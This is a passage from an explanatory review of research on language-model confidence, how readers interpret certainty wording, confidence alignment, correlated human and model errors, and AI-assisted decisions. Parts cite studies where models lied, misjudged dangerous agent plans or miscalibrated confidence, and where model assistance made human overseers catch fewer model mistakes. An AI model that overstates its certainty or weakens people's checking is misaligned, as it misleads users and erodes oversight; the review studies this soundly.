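If researchers asked this model what "very likely" means, its answer might be 85 percent, the same as people's. The 25-point gap would remain, because it is the difference between what the phrase means and how often the model is right when it uses it. Teaching the model a more human understanding of the phrase couldn't close that gap.

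The developer could have the model say "somewhat likely" instead, which people read as 59 percent. That would nearly remove the calibration error but, as with the model that states 65 percent for every answer, it wouldn't help anyone find the mistakes. Suppose instead that an internal signal separates the answers into two groups of 50, with 90 percent right in the first and 30 percent right in the second. The model could call answers in the first group "highly probable", which people read as 90 percent, and those in the second "somewhat unlikely" to be right, which people read as 31 percent. The words would then be well calibrated and useful for deciding what to check.

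### What readers think a model knows

Real answers often contain no certainty phrases, so readers have to judge a model's certainty from its explanation. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much information about the model's certainty readers miss. In two experiments with a total of 301 participants, people read a question and a model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. They didn't see the model's confidence, which the researchers calculated from token probabilities.

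The models are old by now: GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and the mini version of GPT-4o. In the first experiment, the researchers simply asked each model to explain its answer. These are the AUROCs for the models' own confidence and for the readers' estimates:

| Model | Type of question | Model's confidence | Readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
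| GPT-4o mini | short answer | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models had useful information about which answers were right, but very little of it reached the readers, a problem Steyvers and colleagues call the discrimination gap. They also found a calibration gap. Readers' estimates had a much larger expected calibration error (ECE) than the models' confidence, mostly because readers overestimated the models' accuracy. Readers who rated their knowledge of a topic highly did no better than those who didn't. Both groups had an ECE of about 0.29 when reading GPT-3.5's answers.

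The choice of questions may explain some of the readers' overconfidence. The researchers picked questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, and the three models got only 50 to 63 percent of them right. A reader who knew roughly how often models are right on ordinary questions could have overestimated their accuracy on these. The choice of questions wouldn't explain the discrimination gap, because AUROC doesn't depend on the average level of the estimates.

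In the second experiment, the models expressed one of three levels of certainty ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure") with a long explanation, a short one or none. Participants' estimates rose with each step in certainty, so they understood the phrases in the intended order. Their estimates also rose with the length of the explanation, but longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when participants saw only the answer and the phrase.

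The models had produced wording at all three levels of certainty regardless of their actual confidence. To find out what would happen if the wording matched a model's confidence, the researchers kept only the cases where it did. For example, if a model's confidence in an answer was low, they kept the estimates of people who had read "I am not sure" and discarded the others. Both gaps narrowed for all three models, though readers generally remained less well calibrated than the models.

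This is good evidence for part of step 3 of the argument, that people can understand a model's confidence. Readers could use ordinary expressions of doubt when those expressions were based on an informative signal. But no participant used a model whose wording always matched its confidence. Someone who did might learn to rely on the wording more, or stop noticing it.

Matched wording also didn't help participants answer the multiple-choice questions themselves. They agreed with the model in 82 percent of cases. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of the same questions. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know a better one, whereas a nurse who doubts an answer about a drug interaction can look it up.

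Nobody seems to have repeated these experiments with models released in 2026. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a study of a related question, compared a baseline with three displays that showed uncertainty for individual tokens, for relations or for the whole output. Participants' average confidence in the model's responses was between 3.4 and 3.6 on a five-point scale in all four conditions, with no significant difference. They were more confident when the model was right, whichever display they saw. These results are compatible with those of Steyvers and colleagues, who varied how much certainty the model expressed, because the new study varied how finely the display divided up information that its researchers considered largely the same.

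### Judging a model by its other answers

Readers also judge a model by its earlier correct answers. If a chatbot has just explained a difficult drug interaction correctly, a nurse may trust it on an easier one without paying much attention to its wording. That would be sensible with a pharmacist, because pharmacists who know the hard cases usually know the easy ones too.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people make such inferences. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements across 79 kinds of task. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. When they did, the changes followed patterns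 that a small language model could learn to predict, with an AUROC of 0.81.

Models often broke those patterns. Llama 2 70B, for instance, worked out which position one footballer ended up playing after several swaps, but failed on an almost identical question about another player. People who saw the right answer became more confident that the model would get the second question right.

Vafa and colleagues used their small language model to simulate what people would believe about eight models after seeing one answer, then scored how well those beliefs matched the models' actual results. GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569, when right and wrong answers counted equally. It had the worst score, 0.379, when each wrong answer counted 99 times as much as a right one. The researchers conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

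That conclusion needs some care because GPT-4 was barely worse than the others under the second weighting, where scores ran only from 0.379 to 0.392. Those scores mostly reflect how doubtful people would be about the questions a model gets wrong. They imply that people would have given each of the eight models slightly more than a 60 percent chance of correctly answering the questions it failed. GPT-4's lead under equal weighting could also come simply from being right more often. If people gave every question a 62 percent chance, a model with 79 percent accuracy would score 0.57, even though people had not distinguished between the questions.

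The survey covered only language models, so it doesn't show whether people generalise differently from a person's answers than from a model's. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted an AI model's choices in a series of decision problems. On average, their predictions were much closer to people's choices than to the model's.

An earlier study, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), found that people expect an AI system's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. Both results suggest that people judge models much as they would judge a person, and that this can cause mistakes. So even when a model's wording is accurate, its previous answers may mislead the reader about the next one.

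### Should models express doubt as people do?

Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* that models should follow human conventions when they signal doubt, because users will inevitably treat a conversational system somewhat like a person. They don't want models to seem more human in general.

They also point out that a number can suggest more precision than anyone has. An answer of "63 percent" seems calculated, whereas "probably" marks the estimate as rough. Individual people also tend to use their own uncertainty words consistently, so others can learn what they mean by them. Readers could learn a model's usage in the same way, but at present models' wording varies too much between contexts.

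Numerical ratings can also be uninformative. Kumaran reports that 98.6 percent of Gemma 4 31B's valid numerical ratings on one set of questions were exactly 100, so even three certainty phrases, used sensibly, would have given users more information.

The main objection is that people hedge for many reasons besides doubt. According to the research that Ulmer and colleagues review, people hedge more when speaking to someone of higher status, when the news is bad and when they might be blamed for a mistake. Listeners take "possible" to mean a higher probability when a doctor is talking about deafness than about insomnia, even if the two are equally common, because they suspect the doctor of being tactful. If a model hedged for tact as well as for doubt, a nurse reading that a severe reaction is "possible" would have to guess how much of the hedge was tact.

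Models already seem to have picked up some of these habits. Ulmer and colleagues gave six commercial models the same 250 trivia questions in different roles, such as an employee trying to impress a boss or a suspect under interrogation. Both the way the models expressed uncertainty and their calibration changed with the role. Across all the tests, including one on different subjects, calibration errors reached 44 percent. Some models used confident words mainly on right answers, while others used them more on wrong ones.

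Human-like expression can also reinforce the habit of judging a model like a person. When a model says "I'm fairly sure, but let me think," users may assume it knows its limits as a colleague would. People's confidence is a poor standard to copy because people tend to be too sure, and Michael and colleagues found that current models share this tendency.

These objections apply much more to copying people's reasons for hedging than to copying what their words mean. A developer can have a model use "very likely" only for answers that are right about 85 percent of the time, regardless of who is asking or how bad the news is. Ulmer and colleagues' call for consistent wording supports this. Their proposal to adapt expressions of uncertainty to each user's risk tolerance could undermine it, because a cautious user and a bold one might then hear different words for the same probability.

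Researchers have started to train models to use certainty words the way people understand them. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a method that takes a model's confidence, selects a phrase that people associate with that probability, and adds it to the answer. The method matches phrases to probabilities using a meta-analysis of how people interpret 35 common expressions.

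This method measures confidence by comparing an answer with the model's other answers to the same question. If the model gives the same wrong answer every time, the trained version will call that answer "almost certain". To prevent this, a developer would have to check how often answers at each level of agreement are right, and choose the phrases to match.

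## Decisions made with a model's confidence

Suppose the nurse's chatbot is well calibrated and describes its certainty in words that the nurse reads correctly. The nurse still has to decide whether to give the two drugs, and usually has an opinion before asking. The important measure is then how well the nurse decides with both opinions. If the chatbot reasons much as the nurse does, the nurse might find it easier to see when to defer to it. But they might also make the same mistake, and the nurse might take their agreement for confirmation.

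### Calibrated opinions that don't combine

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, study yes-or-no decisions. A person forms some confidence that an outcome will occur, sees a model's confidence in the same outcome, and then chooses. They call the person rational if higher confidence never turns a yes into a no. For example, someone who gives a drug when both confidences that it is safe are 70 percent should also give it when both are 80 percent.

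They prove that a perfectly calibrated model may not let such a person decide well. Even if the outcome also becomes more likely as the person's own confidence rises, every rational way of deciding can fall short of the best one. This happens in the following invented example, where the four cases are equally common:

| Person's confidence | Model's confidence | How often the outcome occurs | Best decision |
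|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% | yes |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 20% | no |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 20% | no |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 100% | yes |

The model and the person are both calibrated. When the model's confidence is 0.4, the outcome occurs in 60 percent of one half of the cases and 20 percent of the other half, which averages 40 percent. When its confidence is 0.6, the rates in the two halves are 20 and 100 percent, which average 60 percent. The same calculation works for the person.

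The best policy is right 80 percent of the time, but it requires saying yes when the person's and the model's confidence are both low and switching to no when one of them rises, which a rational person won't do. The best rational policy is to say yes only when both are 0.6, which is right 75 percent of the time. Following the model alone is right 60 percent of the time.

Calibration averages over everything the person might be thinking. Even if a model is calibrated, the outcome can therefore be less likely when the model is more confident, among the cases where the person estimates the probability at 0.4. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez show that this can happen even if the model's confidence equals the true probability given everything the model can observe, because the person may know things that the model doesn't.

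They measure the problem by the maximum alignment error:

MAE = max [P(Y = 1 | A = a, H = h) − P(Y = 1 | A = a′, H = h′)], over all a ≤ a′ and h ≤ h′

Here Y = 1 means that the outcome occurs, A is the model's confidence that it will, and H is the person's. The error is the largest drop in the outcome's frequency when at least one of these confidences rises and neither falls. In the table it is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. If there is no such drop, the person and the model have confidence alignment, and some rational policy is also the best policy.

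The theorem also bounds the loss when alignment is imperfect. If a right decision scores one point and a wrong one scores zero, some rational policy comes within 2.5 times the alignment error of the best possible score. With an alignment error of 0.02, that policy loses at most 5 percentage points. With an error of 0.4, the bound is 100 points, the largest loss possible, though the actual loss in the table is 5. So a small alignment error means that some rational policy loses little, but we can't infer from a large one how much a person will lose.

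One remedy is multicalibration, which here means calibrating the model separately at each level of the person's confidence. When the person says 0.4, the model's 0.4 becomes 0.6 and its 0.6 becomes 0.2. When the person says 0.6, the model's 0.4 becomes 0.2 and its 0.6 becomes 1. The alignment error is now zero, and anyone who says yes whenever the model's number exceeds one half gets the full 80 percent. But the system has to know the person's confidence before it states its own, so a chatbot would have to ask the nurse first. Its developer would also need records of how cases turned out at each level of nurses' confidence.

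### A card game with adjustable alignment

*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) tested whether alignment matters to real people, using a card game with 703 participants. Of these, 302 only supplied data for recalibrating the AI, and the rest played in four groups of about 100. In each of 24 rounds, a participant saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black ones, guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the pile, and stated how confident they were that it was red. The participant then saw the AI's confidence and could revise both answers.

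The AI was calibrated by design in the first three groups. Each of its confidence values came up with two piles, one with more reds than the value implied and one with fewer by the same amount. The researchers varied the alignment by controlling which 21 cards people saw:

- **Unbiased cards.** Participants saw a random sample, and the maximum alignment error was 0.06.
- **Cards pushed away from the AI's number.** If the pile had more reds than the AI's confidence implied, participants tended to see extra reds. The error was 0.10.
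- **Cards pushed towards the AI's number.** If the pile had more reds than the AI's confidence implied, participants tended to see too few. The error was 0.20.

Pushing people's evidence towards the AI's opinion therefore gave the worst alignment of the three, so confidence alignment is clearly something other than agreement.

The right colour was the one that made up most of the pile. Participants who started with the wrong colour ended up with the right one more often in the two better-aligned groups than in the worst-aligned group, by at least 15 percentage points. In some games, though, the AI misled participants in the better-aligned groups who had started with the right colour.

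The theorem doesn't fully explain this gain. The best score a rational player could have reached was almost the same in every group, but people's actual scores differed more. A likelier reason is that the AI disagreed with participants more often in the better-aligned groups, which gave people whose first guess was wrong more chances to be corrected. Better calibration doesn't explain the gain, since the AI's measured calibration error was lowest in the worst-aligned group (0.036, against 0.055 and 0.090). The groups also saw different cards, so their wrong guesses came from different kinds of pile. The researchers compared people by whether their first guess was right, but that doesn't make the wrong guessers in one group equivalent to those in another.

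The fourth group gives a cleaner comparison because its participants saw the same kind of cards as the worst-aligned group, but with an AI that the researchers had recalibrated at each level of participants' confidence. Recalibration reduced the maximum alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12. Optimal guesses became about 2 percentage points more common, whether a participant's first guess was right or wrong, though the evidence was strong only for those whose first guess was right. This result is more relevant to developers, who can change the model's numbers but not what users know. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a larger gain from finer recalibration with more data, but the gain shown so far is small.

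### Learning when to rely on the model

People mostly learn when to rely on a model by using it, and confidence alignment should make this easier. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, analyse someone who repeatedly makes the same kind of decision and learns the outcome each time. They measure regret, the total value lost over T decisions compared with someone who knew the best policy from the start.

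Suppose the person has four levels of confidence and the model has 100. Without alignment, the learner has to discover the best decision separately for each of the 400 combinations. With perfect alignment, the learner only has to find four thresholds, one for each level of the person's confidence. The best decision is yes whenever the model's confidence exceeds the threshold for that level.

In general, no learner can guarantee that its regret over T decisions grows more slowly than √(|H|·|B|·T), where |H| and |B| are the numbers of confidence levels that the person and the model use. If alignment is perfect, a simple algorithm achieves regret that grows as √(|H|·T·log T), however many levels the model uses. On data from two experiments, one of them the card game, an algorithm that assumed perfect alignment could do better than one that assumed nothing. Alignment in those data was imperfect,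 but a weaker form of it was enough.

This is an advantage of alignment that the earlier theorem didn't cover. However, the learner in the analysis is an algorithm that remembers every past case, so the result concerns how much there is to learn rather than how quickly a nurse would learn it. The analysis also assumes that the decision maker finds out what would have happened either way, but a nurse who withholds a safe combination of two drugs never finds out that it was safe.

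### A condition on numbers, not representations

Confidence alignment is different from representational alignment, despite the similar name. It is a condition on the person's confidence, the model's confidence and the outcome, so researchers can check it with a record of those three. They don't need the model's internal activity or any similarity judgements.

The matrix G in the earlier example made a network's representations far less human-like but didn't change its confidence in any answer, so its alignment error with any given person would stay the same. In the card game, recalibration nearly halved the alignment error by changing the AI's confidence values, although the AI had no concepts that could have become more human-like.

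The alignment error can be zero even when the two confidences are uncorrelated. In the table of four cases, they are uncorrelated because every combination is equally common. If the outcome occurred 30, 50, 50 and 70 percent of the time in those rows, both parties would still be calibrated, but the alignment error would be zero. This kind of alignment also differs from uncertainty alignment, which concerns only whether people and models are unsure about the same items.

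So the results on confidence alignment don't support the four-step argument, despite the similar name. A model with human-like representations might have a lower alignment error with its users, but the theorem doesn't imply this.

### What agreement is worth

Suppose the nurse and the chatbot both conclude that the drugs are safe. How much more confident the nurse should become depends on how often they are both wrong about the same case.

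Take two judges who are each right on 80 percent of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, both are right 64 percent of the time and both are wrong 4 percent of the time, so when they agree they are right in 64 of 68 cases, or 94 percent. If one judge merely duplicates the other, they always agree and are right 80 percent of the time. The table fills in some values around these two:

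| Correlation between their errors | How often they agree | How often they are right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 60% | 100% |
| 0 | 68% | 94% |
| 0.41 | 81% | 87% |
| 0.60 | 87% | 84% |
| 1 | 100% | 80% |

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of 0.41 between the errors of people and those of a language model, and 0.60 between the errors of two language models.

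As judges become more alike, they agree more often, and each agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a model to think like its users. To the extent that step 2 of the argument is true and the model and its user weigh similar considerations, the model's agreement gives the user less new evidence, and the model is less likely to disagree when the user is wrong.

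### Counting the same evidence twice

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, turn this worry into a model of when assistance helps. They imagine a pool of cues, or separate pieces of evidence, of which the person has some and the AI has some. The overlap coefficient λ is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has:

λ = (cues that both have) / (all the AI's cues)

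If a nurse and a chatbot both rely on the same warning in a drug handbook, their opinions amount to one piece of evidence. Someone who treats the chatbot's opinion as independent counts the warning twice. Psychologists and economists call this correlation neglect and have observed it in several experiments.

A person who knew the overlap and allowed for it would never do worse with the AI than without it. With correlation neglect, there are three possibilities. The person alone may do best, the person with the AI may do best, or the AI alone may do best. Which one applies depends on the overlap and on the precision of the AI, meaning how little noise there is in its estimate. These are the ranges their formulas give when the person's own evidence is exactly as informative as what everyone knew beforehand. The AI's precision is a multiple of the person's:

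| Overlap | Person alone is best | Person with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | never | below 1.71 | above 1.71 |
| 0.7 | below 0.80 | 0.80 to 1.06 | above 1.06 |
| 0.8 | below 1 | never | above 1 |

Even a weak AI helps when the overlap is below one half, because most of what it contributes is new. Above one half, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, because the double counting does more harm than the new evidence does good. At 0.8, either this person or the AI should decide alone, however strong the AI is.

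High overlap and representational alignment are different things. A chatbot could organise drugs just as the nurse does and still have read studies that the nurse hasn't. That combination of familiar concepts and new evidence would be good. Training a model to have more human-like concepts may also give it more human-like mistakes, but this has to be tested, because this theory doesn't predict it either way.

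In a follow-up by largely the same group, *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) let the person also give the AI's evidence too much or too little weight. Giving it too little can compensate for double counting, so correcting people's distrust doesn't always help. When the person's and the AI's evidence overlap heavily, a more capable AI can even make a person who ignores the overlap less accurate, because there is more shared evidence to count twice.

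They estimated these tendencies from ChatBench, a dataset in which 643 workers answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Assistance raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, yet the workers gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. GPT-4o would have done better alone than the workers did with it. Giving the AI's information the right weight would have raised the workers' accuracy by about 2.6 more points with GPT-4o and by close to zero with Llama.

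This underweighting is compatible with earlier experiments in which readers overestimated how often models were right. A person can think too well of a model's answers in general and still stick to their own answer when the two conflict. Kong and colleagues could estimate the workers' correlation neglect only roughly, because the overlap in ChatBench was fairly small.

### How often people and models err together

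Even without any double counting, shared errors make it hard to benefit from a model whose quality one doesn't know. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when a person can be certain of doing better by using the model's prediction. If the person knew exactly how the model's predictions relate to the truth, any new information in them would help. If the person knows only that the predictions are at least somewhat informative, an improvement is guaranteed when the two parties' errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated. When the errors are positively correlated, the guarantee requires

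γ < δ × (share of the person's own signal that is noise)

where γ is the largest plausible covariance between the two errors and δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the model's prediction and the truth. An expert's signal contains little noise, so the right-hand side is small. The better the nurse already is, the less shared error the nurse can afford.

Byun and Wilder then measured the correlation using OpenAI's GPT-5 models. It was 0.216 for predictions of effect sizes in 43 social-science survey experiments and 0.963 for ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events with 7,383 human forecasts.

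The second figure probably exaggerates how alike the forecasters' reasoning is. Two forecasters who answered 50 percent to every question would have perfectly correlated errors even if they reasoned differently, because neither could foresee the outcomes. The squared errors are also strangely large, at 0.514 for people and 0.451 for the model, when always answering 50 percent would score 0.25 on yes-or-no questions. The social-science figure is easier to interpret and suggests modest overlap.

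They also tried to make the model's errors more useful by changing its instructions, for example by telling it to argue against the obvious answer. The correlation became negative in only one of 12 combinations of instructions and tasks, at −0.338 in the social-science data. In that case, combining the two predictions reduced the squared error from 0.00524 to 0.00490. The model's own forecasts had become less accurate, but they added slightly more to what people already knew.

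Shi and colleagues have the most extensive data, with 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items related to AI safety, such as whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous or whether a model was lying. They combined three people's answers to each item by majority or plurality. Without help, these committees were right on 62.5 percent of the items and Claude Sonnet on 65.3 percent. On 12.7 percent of all items, the committee was right and the model was wrong, so someone who always knew which to believe would have scored 78 percent. Both were wrong on the other 22 percent, compared with about 13 percent if their errors had been independent.

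People and models make different mistakes, so combining their judgments can help. But much of that difference disappeared when people worked with a model's help. In one condition, raters saw three candidate answers from the model in random order, with reasons for each. The committees' accuracy on the items that the model alone got wrong fell from 36.7 to 20.6 percent. When Gemini instead helped by dividing the task into parts, accuracy on such items fell similarly, from 36.2 to 21.8 percent. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7 and 64.5 percent, because people did better on the items that the model got right.

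These comparisons are observational, so other differences between the conditions may have contributed. Still, the pattern is a concern for anyone who relies on people to check a model's work. A hospital that measured only overall accuracy would see almost no change after introducing such a system, even though its nurses caught far fewer of the system's mistakes.

Shi and colleagues used confidence to choose between the human and the model answer in 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures, adjustments and human–model pairings. Even with the best selection rule for each combination, the result averaged 0.3 percentage points below whichever party was better alone. Adjusting the confidence values improved their calibration but didn't necessarily make them better at identifying errors. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini, compared with 0.64 for the level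 of agreement within the human committees.

### A successful combination

Combining human and model confidence has worked in other settings. In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024) compared 171 neuroscience experts with three Llama 2 models on a set of 100 test cases. Each case presented two versions of a study's abstract, and the task was to pick the one with the real results. All three models were more accurate than the experts.

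The researchers turned each member's choice into a vote for one version or the other, multiplied it by the member's confidence and by a weight fitted to other cases, and added up the votes. Adding a human to any team of one, two or three models improved the team, even though the human was its weakest member. When the researchers left out confidence, adding a human no longer helped reliably. On a second task, recognising objects in noisy images, adding a human also improved the teams, but confidence made no difference.

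Yáñez and colleagues attribute the success to two conditions. Members have to be right more often when they are more confident, and they have to find different items difficult. The second condition held because the three models resembled one another more than they resembled people. A more human-like model might have helped the team less if it had found the same abstracts difficult as people did.

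It isn't clear why this worked when the selection rules that Shi and colleagues tested did not. The method probably doesn't explain it, because with one person, one model and two options, adding up weighted votes means following whoever has the higher weighted confidence, much as some of those rules did. The signals and tasks differed more. Yáñez and colleagues measured a model's confidence by how much more probable it rated one abstract than the other, which a user never sees. They also deliberately chose models that weren't far better than people, because a partner who is hardly ever wrong gains little from help. The Llama 2 models date from 2023, and experts might have much less to add to a current model.

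A formula combined the votes in this study, so the experts never saw the models' answers. Their judgements were therefore independent of the models', but the nurse's wouldn't be.

### People's confidence drifts towards the model's

*As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that asking people for their opinion before showing them a model's may not be enough to protect their independence. In its experiment, 270 people predicted from census details whether someone earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. They answered 40 questions alone, 40 with an AI and 40 alone again. In the middle stage, they always gave their own answer and confidence before seeing the AI's.

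The AI was right on 80 percent of the questions in that stage, with an average confidence of 80.4 percent. While participants worked with it, their average confidence in their own answers moved closer to the AI's, and some of this change persisted after they stopped. The shift was weaker when participants learned after each question whether they had been right. It was much the same whether the AI advised them, had an equal say or made the decision itself.

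Participants' accuracy without the AI's help stayed at about 64 percent throughout. If someone with that accuracy starts out 70 percent confident and drifts to 76, their overconfidence doubles from 6 points to 12, and they become less willing to accept a correction from the AI. Someone who began at 55 percent would become better calibrated by drifting up to 64, although neither person's ability would have improved.

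No group worked without the AI throughout, so practice could account for part of the change. The researchers also measured drift in average confidence, which isn't the same as losing independence on particular questions. If everyone's confidence rose by the same amount, people would still be most sure of the same answers as before. But any drift is a problem for methods that rely on a person's confidence. A system that recalibrated the model at each level of the nurse's confidence would use records of what the nurse's "70 percent" had meant, and those records could become outdated as the nurse worked with it.

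### Does a more human-like model improve decisions?

No study seems to have varied how closely a model's representations match people's and then measured how well people rely on the model. Several studies come close, but each leaves out a necessary part of that test.

In *TUX*, Li, Min and colleagues (2026) compared how 241 people and 200 language-model agents placed ideas on scales, such as bungee jumping between "stressful" and "thrilling". Agents with personality profiles similar to a person's placed ideas somewhat more like that person than randomly chosen agents did. The study measured how closely individual people and models agree about concepts, which most alignment scores ignore, but the participants never used the agents' advice.

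Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, varied how much an AI advisor had in common with its user. They asked 121 people about their values, then showed them advice on everyday dilemmas from three advisors. The first shared the participant's values and recommended the decision those values favoured. The second recommended the same decision for different reasons. The third appealed to the participant's values but recommended the opposite decision. Participants chose to ask the third advisor most often, 40 percent of the time, so people may welcome disagreement from an advisor that seems to share their values.

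Sharing reasons wasn't enough for people to hand over control, though. Participants rejected all the advisors 12 percent of the time when choosing one to consult, and 38 percent of the time when choosing one to act on their behalf. This experiment tested similarity in written reasons. Because its dilemmas had no right answers, it can't show whether people relied on the advisors when they should have.

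*Representational alignment supports effective machine teaching* (2024), cited in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (2025), links the right kind of representational similarity to effective teaching. But a student who learns well from a model may still not be good at telling when the model is wrong.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect mixed results. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) describes a trade-off between winning people's trust by aligning with them and improving the human-AI team's decisions by supplying what people lack. According to its analysis, no single model can do both as well as possible in every case. It proposes a set of specialised models and a system that adapts to the situation. This approach increased team accuracy by up to 9 percent over a standard AI, even though the specialised models were individually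 less accurate.

An experiment on representational alignment would have to separate these effects. Researchers could show one group of people an ordinary image model's answers and stated confidence, and show another group those of its AligNet-retrained version. They would choose images on which both models are equally accurate and adjust the stated confidence so that both are equally calibrated. Without equal accuracy, people might do better with the retrained model simply because it was right more often. Participants would give their own answer and confidence before seeing the model's. The researchers could then compare how often each group accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones, and whether the retrained model shared more of people's mistakes.
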